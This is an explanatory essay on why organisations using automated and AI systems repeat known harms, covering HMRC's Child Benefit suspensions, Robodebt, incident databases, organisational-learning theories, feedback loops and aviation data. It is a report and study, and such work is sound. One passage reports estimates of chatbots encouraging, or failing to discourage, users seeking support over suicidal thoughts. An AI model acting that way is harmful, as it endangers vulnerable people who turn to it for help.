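# Why organisations that use AI repeat the same harms

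## What counts as a repeated harm

Police forces, benefit agencies, employers and hospitals use software to help decide whom to investigate, pay, hire or treat. Some of the resulting harms have happened before, publicly and in much the same way. Between 2014 and 2016 a contractor named Concentrix checked tax credit claims for Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), by matching them against other data. *HMRC’s contract with Concentrix*, a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, says that claimants successfully challenged 32% of Concentrix's decisions to stop or change an award. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC matched Child Benefit claims against travel records in 2025, suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and later cleared 59% of them.

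The two schemes did harm in the same way. A data match put the burden of proof on the claimant, and money stopped for people who were entitled to it. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into HMRC’s contract with Concentrix* (2017) describes how Concentrix wrote to claimants for evidence and then decided, whether or not any came back. In 2025 HMRC instead suspended payments when it sent the letter.

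### Terms

In both cases HMRC was the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses a system on people. The developer builds the system, and is often a supplier with many deployers as customers. In practice the two roles are not clearly separate. For Child Benefit, the Home Office did the matching and HMRC acted on the results. An automated system is any software that makes or influences a decision, from a fixed rule to a model that has learned its rule from data.

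An incident is an event in which an AI or other automated system contributes to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Official definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act bases its reporting duty on harm that has already happened, while California's law also covers some events that only raise the risk of harm.

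The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures drawn mostly from press reports, includes near misses but defines them narrowly. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts it as a near miss if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because then a built-in safeguard worked. The rule keeps the catalogue manageable, but it leaves out some useful warnings. In HMRC's 2024 pilot of the travel-data scheme, staff checked each match against payroll tax records and rejected 12% of them because the claimants were evidently still working in Britain. The editors' rule would not count those matches as near misses, even though they were the clearest sign HMRC had of what would happen if it dropped the check.

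A repeat is a harm that comes about in the same way as an earlier, known one. HMRC wrongly suspended some 14,000 claimants in one rollout, but that is one failure with many victims. It counts as a repeat only if it came about in a way that HMRC or others already knew about. Any total of repeats also depends on how incidents are separated and counted. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to record a recurring failure as one incident or many. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could record the scandal as a single incident or record each family's case separately, and they could not say with confidence when it started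 or ended.

### Three kinds of repeat

Some repeats happen within one organisation. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) records that Detroit's police made three false arrests using facial recognition, and lost a lawsuit, before they changed how they use it. Others happen across a sector, when one organisation repeats a harm that another has already caused publicly. HMRC's suspensions came years after Australia's Robodebt scheme had used data matching to demand that welfare recipients disprove debts. Still others involve one product sold to many users. The paper counts seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings.

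The distinction matters because it determines who needed to learn from the earlier harm. A police force can learn from its own arrests by checking its own files. It is harder for a British agency to learn from an Australian failure, because it has to hear about the failure and recognise that its own plan is similar, even though the benefit, the data and the law will all be different. With a shared product, the developer can in principle fix the fault once for every customer, if it accepts that the fault is its own. When a model for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson responded that customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

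The AI Incident Database classes a new event as a "variant" of an earlier one when both involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm. This works well for repeated harms from one product, but it would not link Robodebt to the HMRC case, because the two shared no software.

### Why fixed rules belong here

HMRC's scheme didn't need machine learning. The Home Office looked for claimants whom airline data showed as out of the country for more than 12 weeks, a rule that a clerk with enough time could have applied. Robodebt also ran on arithmetic. Such schemes often appear in public records as AI anyway. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's monitor of AI incidents in the news, for example, includes the Child Benefit affair under the machine-generated headline *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025).

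The case is relevant whether or not that label fits, because the harm came from HMRC's own choices to let a match stop a payment and to do so before anyone had looked at the payroll. An agency could make the same choices with a learned model in place of the rule. Repeated failures also happen outside AI. In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a study of engineers at a national space research centre, every engineer interviewed reported meeting the same types of failure several times, across projects or stages of development.

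Robodebt and HMRC are fixed-rule cases, so they are good evidence about how organisations handle warnings but of little use for working out how to test a learned model. A learned model can fail in ways that nobody wrote down, and its accuracy can fall when the population it is used on changes.

### Missing memory or missing motive

When Sean McGregor launched the AI Incident Database, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) argued that AI systems cause harm "without a collective memory of their failings", so companies repeat one another's mistakes. The database is meant to provide that memory. For example, a risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation could search it for "translate", find the case of a user whom police arrested after "good morning" was translated as "attack them", and make sure that the new feature labels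 its output as machine translation. McGregor wrote that once somebody has listed and shared the bad outcomes, companies can no longer proceed in ignorance of them.

Organisations can, however, know about a hazard and proceed anyway. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviews disasters from Chernobyl to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and concludes that people knew of the hazards beforehand, but incentives, haste and a dislike of bad news kept organisations from acting. In one case, risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that showed a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings, and they responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank. The bank had the finding in its own files, so a better archive would not have helped.

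Kroll and colleagues apply this to AI companies, where they say safety reviewers have no veto and release schedules take priority over mitigation. Their evidence about AI is thinner than for the older disasters and relies on analogy. One of their AI examples even counts against their argument. The developers of a widely used American health care model worried about racial bias, but did not see that using past spending as a stand-in for medical need would understate the needs of Black patients, on whom the health care system spends less. McGregor's database was meant for developers like these, who had a motive to prevent harm but lacked the knowledge.

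McGregor has since moved some way towards the rival view. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he argues that companies have not shared their incidents as he had hoped because a plaintiff's lawyer can demand a written record of harm in court. If that is right, firms lack records of past harms partly because they lack a motive to keep them, since the records could be used to show what they knew.

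The Child Benefit scheme shows how the two can mix inside one organisation. HMRC understood from the start that airline data record an intention to travel and cannot show by themselves where someone lives. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family affected by this limitation when their child had a seizure at the departure gate. The pilot included a payroll check to catch such errors. For the full rollout, HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned to use. It judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff it used instead and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. The National Audit Office found that HMRC made no formal assessment of the risk and had put no single senior official in charge.

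HMRC's incentives pushed in the same direction. It expected the scheme to return £14 for every £1 spent, and its performance measures tracked compliance outcomes but included little about claimants' experiences. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. But it had brought back a simplified payroll check within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, and when it restarted the scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove eligibility before suspending payments. The speed of the first fix suggests that HMRC was not simply indifferent, although ignorance explains very little of what happened.

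If organisations repeat harms mainly because they lack memory of past failures, repeats should become rarer once a failure is well documented and easy to find. If they mainly lack motive to prevent them, documentation alone should change little, and repeats should fall when the organisation that caused a harm bears the consequences.

### Why a count of repeats proves little

Testing those predictions requires counting uses as well as harms. Suppose a system makes one harmful error in every 1,000 uses, and deployers use it 10,000 times in a year. It causes 10 harms. The next year the developer halves the error rate, to 1 in 2,000, but use grows to 100,000, so the system causes 50 harms. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the developer had learned nothing, even though each use had become half as likely to cause harm.

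Public records add a further distortion because they include only reported harms. If the share of harms reported rises from 10% to 20% over the same year, perhaps because journalists take an interest, the number of recorded cases rises from 1 to 10.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these factors in a real case. It estimates how many conversations American users had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of them the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. Between 2024 and 2025, the total rose from about 4 million to 12 million and the number of harmful conversations from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to roughly a third. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates OpenAI's figures for its own products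 to the whole market, and the researchers' model gave a weight of only 59% to the explanation that use was growing while harm per use fell. Still, it shows how total harm can rise while a product improves.

A falling rate does not clear an organisation either, because the organisation may leave one known, preventable cause in place while improvements elsewhere bring the average down. Better evidence of a failure to learn is that someone in the organisation knew the cause and a workable fix was available, but the organisation did not use it. HMRC's first rollout meets that description regardless of the totals, because HMRC had been using the fix and removed it.

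Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis must subtract the harm a system prevents by replacing something worse. People also make the same mistakes repeatedly, as when caseworkers misread files, witnesses pick out the wrong man, or doctors miss sepsis. If the caseworkers in the example above had erred once in 500 decisions, they would have made 200 errors in the 100,000 cases where the software made 50.

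HMRC's figures allow a crude comparison of this sort. In the pilot, 61% of enquiries found an ineligible claim, against 50% in HMRC's other Child Benefit checks, so the new method affected fewer eligible people per enquiry. In the first rollout, without the early payroll check, the figure was about 38%. The National Audit Office cautions that the pilot and the rollout are hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the drop to its later decision to let people confirm eligibility by telephone without documents. Averages also don't show which people the errors affect. People in Northern Ireland who flew out and came home through Dublin and across the land border appeared in the data never to have returned. An error in a rule affects everyone in the same position, whereas a tired caseworker's errors are spread across the population.

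### What each kind of evidence can show

Incident databases can show that a type of harm has recurred, but not how often. Richards and colleagues, who analysed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, warn that it reflects what the English-language press found surprising and what a small group of volunteers then submitted. For that reason, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) treats the same database as a record of reporting patterns. Official inquiries and court files can show who knew what and when, which bears directly on whether an organisation lacked memory of earlier harms or a motive to prevent new ones. But they exist only where a failure became large enough to prompt an inquiry or a victim found a lawyer.

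Error rates have to come from other sources, such as hospital validation studies, which compare a system's predictions with what happened to the patients. Compliance checks on employers show whether a firm has done what a law requires, but a firm can comply fully and still screen people out unfairly. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause. For instance, researchers can plant errors in a machine's advice and count how many the human reviewers catch, though the reviewers know that nobody's benefits or liberty are at stake.

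Studies of lawsuits and audits come closest to showing what makes a deployer change. The cause is also hardest to identify in these studies, because deployers tend to face several pressures at once. HMRC restored its payroll check in the same weeks that claimants' calls increased and newspapers began reporting their stories, and it is difficult to say which of these led to the decision.

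## Theories of why organisations repeat failures

The broadest explanations for a repeated failure are that the organisation lacked the knowledge or the motive to prevent it. Sociologists and management researchers described more specific mechanisms long before any agency used AI to pay benefits. Computer scientists have added two in which a system's own data hide its errors.

### Lessons that fail to become routine

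Levitt and March argued in their research review *Organizational Learning* (1988) that people in organisations mostly follow routines. People look for a procedure that fits the situation more often than they calculate the consequences of each option. An organisation learns when its members draw a conclusion from past results and build it into a routine, which may be a form, a rule, a piece of software or a shared belief about how to do the job. Newcomers can then apply the lesson without knowing the history behind it.

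Following a rule without knowing the reason for it saves effort, but people who don't know the reason may see no harm in dropping the rule. Organisations lose these reasons through staff turnover. HMRC's switch to temporary staff looks a little like this kind of loss, although HMRC still had the pilot's figures.

Organisations can also learn the wrong thing. They judge results against targets, so they do not count a harm as a failure if no target covers it. Levitt and March use the term superstitious learning for cases where managers credit a policy with a success that had other causes. For example, an agency might credit its new fraud-detection software for a fall in fraud that would have happened anyway. In a competency trap, staff become so practised at an inferior procedure that switching to a better one never looks worthwhile, because they would have to learn it from scratch. When a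 policy fails, its advocates tend to conclude that the organisation did not pursue it vigorously enough.

Rare disasters are especially hard to learn from because there are few cases to study, and because arguments over responsibility and liability get in the way of working out what happened. Levitt and March suggest borrowing experience from other organisations, or studying events that could have happened but didn't. The AI Incident Database is an attempt to do both. Levitt and March's warning about borrowed experience applies to any such archive. They say it may be less independent than it looks, and that part of what an organisation hears from others is its own beliefs repeated back to it.

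If this theory is right, repeats should be most common where harms are rare, staff change often and targets don't cover the harm. They should also be more common in organisations powerful enough to ignore competitors, which Levitt and March expect to be less inclined to learn and worse at it. Police forces and benefit agencies have no competitors, so the same should apply to them. A frequent harm with an obvious cause would count against the theory if experienced staff repeated it despite having the lesson written into their procedures. But the theory includes so many ways for learning to go wrong that almost any other single repeat will fit one of them. A better test is to measure statistically whether failures become rarer, relative to activity, as experience accumulates.

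### Correcting the error but keeping the goal

In single-loop learning, people correct an error without questioning the goal they are working to. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, compares this to a thermostat set to 68 degrees, which turns the heat on when the room is too cold. The thermostat would be double-loop learning if it could also question its setting. *What Is An Organization That It May Learn*, by Argyris and Schon, defines the terms more formally. Single-loop learning changes an organisation's strategies and assumptions but not its values, while double-loop learning changes the values as well.

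Argyris and Schon illustrate the difference with a chemical firm that set up a research division in order to grow. The division invented things that the firm could exploit only by selling to consumers, which it had never done. This conflicted with its managers' desire for predictable operations, and making the division more efficient made the conflict worse. To resolve it, the managers had to ask why they wanted growth and predictability and how much of each they would give up. If one faction had overpowered the other, Argyris and Schon would not have called the result learning.

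By this standard, HMRC's restoration of the payroll check was single-loop learning. It made the matches more accurate but did not address whether a match should require a parent to prove anything. The 2026 restart relaxed the demand for proof but kept it in place.

Argyris expects organisations to be bad at double-loop learning because it threatens people. An error is easy to correct if nobody has to admit that a policy was mistaken or that a department was at fault. He regards quality control and audits of quality control as technology for single-loop learning. He describes a newspaper whose senior managers were rivals and hoped that a clearer structure and a new financial information system would help. A year later some errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones were now hidden in the new system.

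The theory predicts that after a scandal an organisation will tighten its checks and the harm will come back in a form that the checks don't cover. It would count against the theory if technical fixes regularly ended repeats while the organisation's goals stayed the same. The evidence for it is mostly case studies by its proponents. Argyris reports that his model of inhibited learning matched every organisation he and Schon had studied up to then, which may mean that the model is true or that it is too vague for any case to contradict.

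### Workarounds that leave the cause in place

*Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. Of the 194 failures recorded, 28 were errors and 166 were what the researchers call problems, such as missing medicines, broken equipment or a normal meal delivered to a diabetic patient. For 93% of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to carry on caring for the patient. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, with extra for her colleagues, which may have left that unit short. Only 7% of responses drew anyone's attention to the cause, even though the researchers counted simply mentioning it to the right person.

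Eight of the nine hospitals were chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing, so poor nursing can't explain the result. Tucker and Edmondson blame qualities that hospitals value. Nurses take personal responsibility for solving problems, their units have no spare time, and managers leave them to run things themselves. Seven of the nine nurses who discussed working around obstacles found it gratifying. Most of those interviewed also believed that their manager expected them to cope alone, and asking for help could look like incompetence. Each successful workaround removes evidence that might have led to a repair and uses up time that somebody could have spent reporting the problem.

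A caseworker who notices that a data match is wrong and clears the claimant is working around the problem, as the nurse did with the linen. The payroll check in HMRC's pilot was also a workaround. It left the travel data as unreliable as before, so the errors reached claimants once HMRC moved the check. Workarounds also depend on somebody noticing the error. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, makes that less likely.

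If this theory is right, failures should keep recurring where staff can patch a fault but lack the time or a safe way to report it. They should become less frequent where managers are present during the work, welcome bad news and act on it. If staff had time to report a fault and did so, but it recurred anyway, the cause would have to lie higher in the organisation. Tucker and Edmondson observed that managers heard about more problems when they were on the unit, but the study did not test any remedy. Its sample was small, and a third of the observation took place in one 47-bed hospital.

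### Normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from escaping. The gas eroded them on several flights before 1986. Engineers could inspect the damage only after a shuttle returned, and each time they made a repair and concluded they understood the problem. The day before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The shuttle took off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew.

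Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015), first published in 1996, describes the Challenger disaster as a case of the normalisation of deviance, in which insiders who repeatedly saw evidence of a fault came to regard the fault as acceptable. Vaughan, a sociologist, began studying the disaster because it looked like misconduct by calculating managers, but she found in the archives that people had consistently followed NASA's decision procedures, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

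Vaughan's later chapter, *System Effects*, explains how this works. The first decision to fly with a flaw seems reasonable, and a safe return makes it a precedent for the next. Warning signs are easy to discount. Some are mixed, because a flight without damage follows one with damage. Some are weak, because the circumstances seem too unusual to recur, and others are so frequent that they look like normal operation. Schedules and budgets discourage people from stopping to analyse an ambiguous problem fully. Reviewers higher up don't intervene because they depend on the project engineers for information. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, and it can happen without anyone hiding anything.

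A benefits agency could gradually accept errors in the same way. If one match in ten is wrong every month and few people complain, staff may come to see a 10% error rate as normal and not be alarmed by 12%.

Kroll and colleagues list Challenger among disasters in which people knew of the hazard but incentives kept the organisation from acting. Vaughan agrees that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings, but argues that they believed the risk was acceptable and that production pressure shaped this belief. The files could in principle settle such a dispute. A series of recorded warnings, each reviewed and accepted under the rules by people who thought it was safe to proceed, supports Vaughan's explanation, normalisation. Evidence that managers privately thought the danger unacceptable and went ahead would support the incentives explanation.

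NASA repeated the failure in 2003. After years of flights on which the agency had treated foam strikes as tolerable, a piece of insulating foam damaged Columbia's wing, and another seven people died. NASA had made many changes after Challenger, including better tracking of faults and a new safety office. But the office lacked the direct authority that the presidential commission had called for, and local safety teams still got their money from the activities they oversaw. Later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again. Vaughan reports that many at NASA saw no parallel between the accidents because they believed so many reforms must have made it a different agency. The Columbia investigators recommended an independent technical authority with its own funds and no responsibility for schedule or cost.

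Vaughan's theory is better at explaining a past disaster than at predicting which tolerated fault will cause the next one. Both of her cases ended in disaster, which makes the gradual acceptance of faults easier to see now than it was at the time. Every shuttle mission produced anomalies in many parts, and most anomalies never hurt anyone. Vaughan also notes that any mistakes the post-Challenger reforms prevented are not visible in hindsight.

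### When a fix does not pay

An organisation can also know exactly what is wrong and leave it alone because the harm costs other people more than it costs the organisation. For an organisation that considers only its own costs, a fix pays if

C < n × Δp × d × L

where C is the cost of the fix, n the number of decisions it would affect, Δp the fall in the chance of harm per decision, d the share of harms that somebody detects, attributes to the organisation and makes it pay for, and L the cost of each harm.

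In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100,000 decisions, and each harm it causes costs the victim $5,000. A $1 million fix would cut the chance of harm per decision by 0.01. It would prevent 1,000 harms worth $5 million, so it would be worthwhile for society. But the organisation would save only d × $5 million, where d is the share of the harm it has to pay for, so the fix pays for itself only if d is above 0.2. If people detect half of the harms, trace half of those to the organisation, and make it pay for half of those traced, d is 0.125. The organisation would then save only $625,000 by spending $1 million, so it is better off leaving the fault in place.

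Several things keep d low. People can't complain about an error they can't see. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a policing list whose keepers would neither reveal the model behind it nor let anyone on the list challenge its data. Responsibility is hard to establish when a deployer can blame the developer and the developer can blame how the deployer set up the system. If many deployers buy from one supplier, each may see too few errors to recognise a pattern. Victims also have to obtain payment, which takes time and often a lawyer. By April 2026 HMRC had compensated fewer than four in a thousand of the claimants it had wrongly suspended. Compensation alone therefore gave HMRC almost no reason to act, although staff time and bad publicity made its true d higher.

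Raising L can encourage an organisation to fix a problem, but it can also backfire. In the example, doubling the charge for each harm to $10,000 lowers the threshold for d to 0.1, so an organisation with a d of 0.15 would now pay for the fix. But McGregor observes that firms avoid written records because lawyers can demand them, which suggests that d may fall as L rises. If the organisation stops keeping records and d drops to 0.08, the fix again costs more than it saves.

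On this theory, repeats should fall when courts, regulators or journalists raise d × L. The theory is weaker at explaining harm that organisations do to themselves. Tucker and Edmondson estimated that workarounds cost a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year in nursing time, yet hospitals let the causes persist. Nurses bore some of that loss through missed breaks and unpaid overtime. But even the hospital's share may never reach managers as a total they could act on, because it is spread over thousands of small delays. The formula also treats the organisation as one decision-maker. In a public body, compensation comes from public funds, so the official who chose to save money on the check may bear none of it.

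### Data that confirm the error

The theories so far assume that evidence of a harm exists, and that people lose it, obscure it with quick fixes, grow used to it or have no reason to act on it. In a data feedback loop, the system's outputs shape the data it later learns from, so its errors can produce data that make them seem correct.

In a hypothetical example, two districts have equal crime, but past records show 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other. Each day the police send their one patrol to the district with more records, and it records one crime. After 100 days the records stand at 160 and 40. The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 80%, although crime has not changed. An analyst who checked the records to test the prediction that the first district has more crime would find it confirmed.

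*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a rule that chooses which district to patrol at random, in proportion to each district's recorded crimes. It represents the records as balls in an urn, red for district A and black for district B. The colour drawn decides where the officer goes, and if the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added. If the districts have equal crime rates, the long-run share of red balls is random, and its distribution depends only on the starting balls. Starting from 60 red and 40 black, the share would usually settle between 50% and 70%, and more patrolling would not reveal that the crime rates are equal. If the rates are 10% in one district and 11% in the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols.

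This happens because the number of crimes recorded in a district depends on how often police patrol it as well as on how much crime occurs there. Let a and b be the shares of patrols that go to districts A and B, and λA and λB their crime rates. New records then arrive in the ratio aλA to bλB, but the police want to know the ratio of λA to λB. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding each district's new records in proportion to its share of patrols. District A keeps a fraction b of its records and district B keeps a fraction a, so the ratio becomes abλA to abλB, which equals λA to λB. In the 60–40 case, if chance decides the patrols and police find one crime on each of 100 days, they would record about 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, and keep about 24 records from each.

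The correction works only if both districts have some chance of being patrolled. Under the harsher rule, where the patrol always goes to the district with more records, the police would discard everything they found and the totals would stay at 60 and 40 for ever. The correction also applies only to crimes that officers discover. Reports from residents don't depend on patrols in the same way, and including them in simulations with data from Oakland, California, weakened the loop but didn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues also assume that discoveries and reports both reflect actual crime. They acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their solution might fail as a result.

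*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions. It compared PredPol, a well-known predictive product, with hot-spot policing, an older practice of sending officers where crime has recently clustered. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol was the most accurate in seven of the eight settings and usually the fairest on average, but its patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight. The bias did not grow steadily, and its direction depended on the data. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, and with all crimes it shifted mostly towards White ones. The simulation treated the city's crime database as complete and ignored any effect of patrols on crime. The paper also describes an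 earlier field trial that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hot spots and days when analysts did. That trial did not examine where patrols concentrated after long use.

If a feedback loop is the cause, independent data such as a survey of victims should disagree with the system's records, and collecting some data regardless of the system's predictions should reduce the error. A feedback loop can't explain Robodebt or the Child Benefit suspensions, because neither scheme's rule learned from its own results.

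### Outcomes that nobody sees

A related problem, which computer scientists call selective labels, arises when a decision determines whether anyone finds out if it was right. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while advising a company that made small loans. When human loan officers had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. There was no such record when the officers had refused a loan that the software would have approved, because the loan was never made.

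Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and refuses 400, of whom 200 would have repaid. It will learn of every default but none of the 200 mistaken refusals. As D'Amour points out, the visible errors mainly hurt the lender, while the invisible ones mainly hurt the applicant. In the incentive formula, d for wrongful refusals is therefore close to zero, and better record-keeping wouldn't raise it because the lender can't observe whether someone it refused would have repaid.

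The same gap appears in bail decisions, where *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that detaining defendants conceals whether they would have returned to court. Doctors, similarly, confirm a disease only in patients they choose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the statistical problem to 1983 and cites later work showing that it can substantially bias estimates of a model's performance. Retraining can combine the two data problems. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker whose system changes the population it judges, and who then sees outcomes only for the people the system accepted.

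An organisation can detect a system's mistaken refusals by approving a small random sample of the people the system would reject, though some of those loans will not be repaid. Where that is too risky, it can give the software's advice to a random subset of officials and leave every decision to people. D'Amour explains that such a trial can measure whether the advice improves decisions, even when some outcomes are missing, provided that the advice affects outcomes only through the decision. The trial can give only a range for how well the software would decide alone, and that range widens with the share of people whom the officials refused but the software would have accepted. If mistaken refusals stayed just as common after an organisation could count them, something other than missing outcomes would be sustaining them.

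| Theory | What should stop repeats | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or misread lessons | Building each lesson, with its reason, into procedures; learning from others' failures and from near misses | Experienced staff repeat a frequent, well-understood harm despite written procedures |
| Single-loop learning | Questioning the policy or goal behind the error | Technical fixes end repeats while goals stay the same |
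| Workarounds | Time and safety to report faults, and managers who act on the reports | Staff report the cause and the harm recurs anyway |
| Normalisation of deviance | Independent reviewers with their own funds, data and power to stop the work | Decision-makers privately thought the risk unacceptable, or no tolerated warnings came first |
| Weak incentives | Making the organisation bear more of the harm, without discouraging records | Organisations leave faults that cost them more than the fix would |
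| Data feedback loops | Correcting records for where the system looked; collecting some data independently of its predictions | Independent data agree with the system's records |
| Missing outcomes | Random approvals, or trials that compare decisions with and without the system | Mistaken refusals stay as common after the organisation can count them |

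## What failure records show, from aviation to AI

For decades, American airlines have had a record of nearly every failure and a count of the flights on which one could have happened. Public records of AI failures miss many failures and don't count the uses in which one could have happened, so the statistical evidence on whether organisations learn from failure comes from older industries.

### Airlines

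In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) followed 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997. They used data on 1,346 events from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents. Some events were accidents, which caused death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The rest were incidents, which in aviation include events that could have affected safety but harmed nobody. They calculated each airline's annual number of events per 100,000 departures, which averaged about four. They tested whether the airline's events over the previous three years predicted that rate, after allowing for its size, age and profits and for the experience of the whole industry.

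Airlines that had suffered more events did go on to have fewer, but the effect was small. Each extra event in the previous year went with about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures. The variety of causes behind the events made more difference. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 types, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and measured variety as

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes that belong to type i. An accident with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64. An accident with one mechanical fault, one pilot error and one maintenance error scores 1.10. When the causes across an airline's past events were more varied by one standard deviation, its later rate was lower by 1.66 events per 100,000 departures, about two-fifths of the average. Variety within single events had roughly half that effect.

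Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that when accidents have varied causes, it is harder to blame the pilot and look no further. An airline executive told them about two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The airline looked for a link and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had hurried both the pilot and the mechanics. Double-loop learning depends on discoveries like this, because the fault lay in a goal. But the statistics can't confirm that varied causes help in this way, since pilots may simply learn more from varied events.

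The study also tested for repeats directly and found, less encouragingly, that an airline that had experienced more failures of one type did not have fewer of that type afterwards, except where the failure had been the only cause of an event. Airlines seem to have been able to fix simple faults, but faults that combined with others came back. The Child Benefit suspensions belong in the second group because unreliable travel data, inexperienced staff and a missing payroll check combined to cause them.

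Airlines did not always learn from each other either. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them. The largest carriers did improve as the industry flew more, but this could be due to better technology or stricter regulation as much as to learning from other airlines' mistakes.

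### Rocket launches and a statistical trap

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared how organisations that launch rockets into orbit learn from failure and from success. It reviewed more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success.

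Organisations learned little from near misses. When the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam in 2002 but returned safely, NASA did only a minimal investigation. After foam destroyed Columbia the next year, a commission reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010) reports Desai's advice to analyse small failures and near misses instead of waiting for major failures.

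However, *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that the usual way of measuring such learning can find it in random data. Suppose a rocket has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on each launch. Between its second and third failures, the count of past failures stays at two while the count of past successes rises until the rocket fails again. A statistical model that includes both counts will therefore associate past successes with a higher risk of failure. To balance this, it will associate past failures with a lower risk, as if the failures had taught something. In the paper's 1,000 simulated datasets, nobody learned anything, yet the model found a statistically significant effect in most of them.

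The paper then applied the usual model to a subset of real liver transplants in the United States. The model estimated that past deaths reduced later ones, but by only half as much as in random data. A corrected test on more than 111,000 transplants measured only whether a death within a day of one operation changed the risk for the centre's next patient. The risk rose by about 0.7 percentage points, from a base of just over 1%. This showed no sign of learning, though the estimate is imprecise and a difficult period at a hospital could produce the same increase.

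*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists both the launch study and the airline study among those that used similar methods, but does not claim to refute either. The launch study looks more open to the paper's criticism because it relied on running totals of successes and failures. In the airline study, Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the last three years, which is close to what the paper recommends, and their main finding concerns the variety of causes rather than the number of failures. The launch industry's overall record also gives reason for caution. In *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures*, Todd, Feast and colleagues (2024) report that more than 5% of orbital launches fail and that this rate has not significantly improved in fifty years. Individual organisations could still be learning if new companies and new rockets keep entering the industry and starting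 again.

### How long lessons last

Both studies also indicate roughly how quickly lessons fade. Haunschild and Sullivan's model fitted best when events from the previous year had full weight, those from two years earlier two-thirds and those from three years earlier one-third. It fitted less well when it used the airline's whole history. If Madsen and Desai's figure of 89% held year after year, about half of what an organisation learned from a failure would be gone after six years, and only about 14% would remain after the 17 years between Challenger and Columbia. These are extrapolations, and the 89% figure may be partly an artefact of the method.

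*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), by Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, describes this fading as one half of a cycle in which serious errors bring attention back to safety. NASA's history fits this pattern. If the pattern holds more widely, a deployer would be most likely to repeat a harm some years after its last scandal, when the people who dealt with it have moved on and nothing has gone publicly wrong since. Checking soon after a failure whether an organisation has adopted a reform would then be little help in predicting whether the reform will last.

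### Why aviation records can show learning

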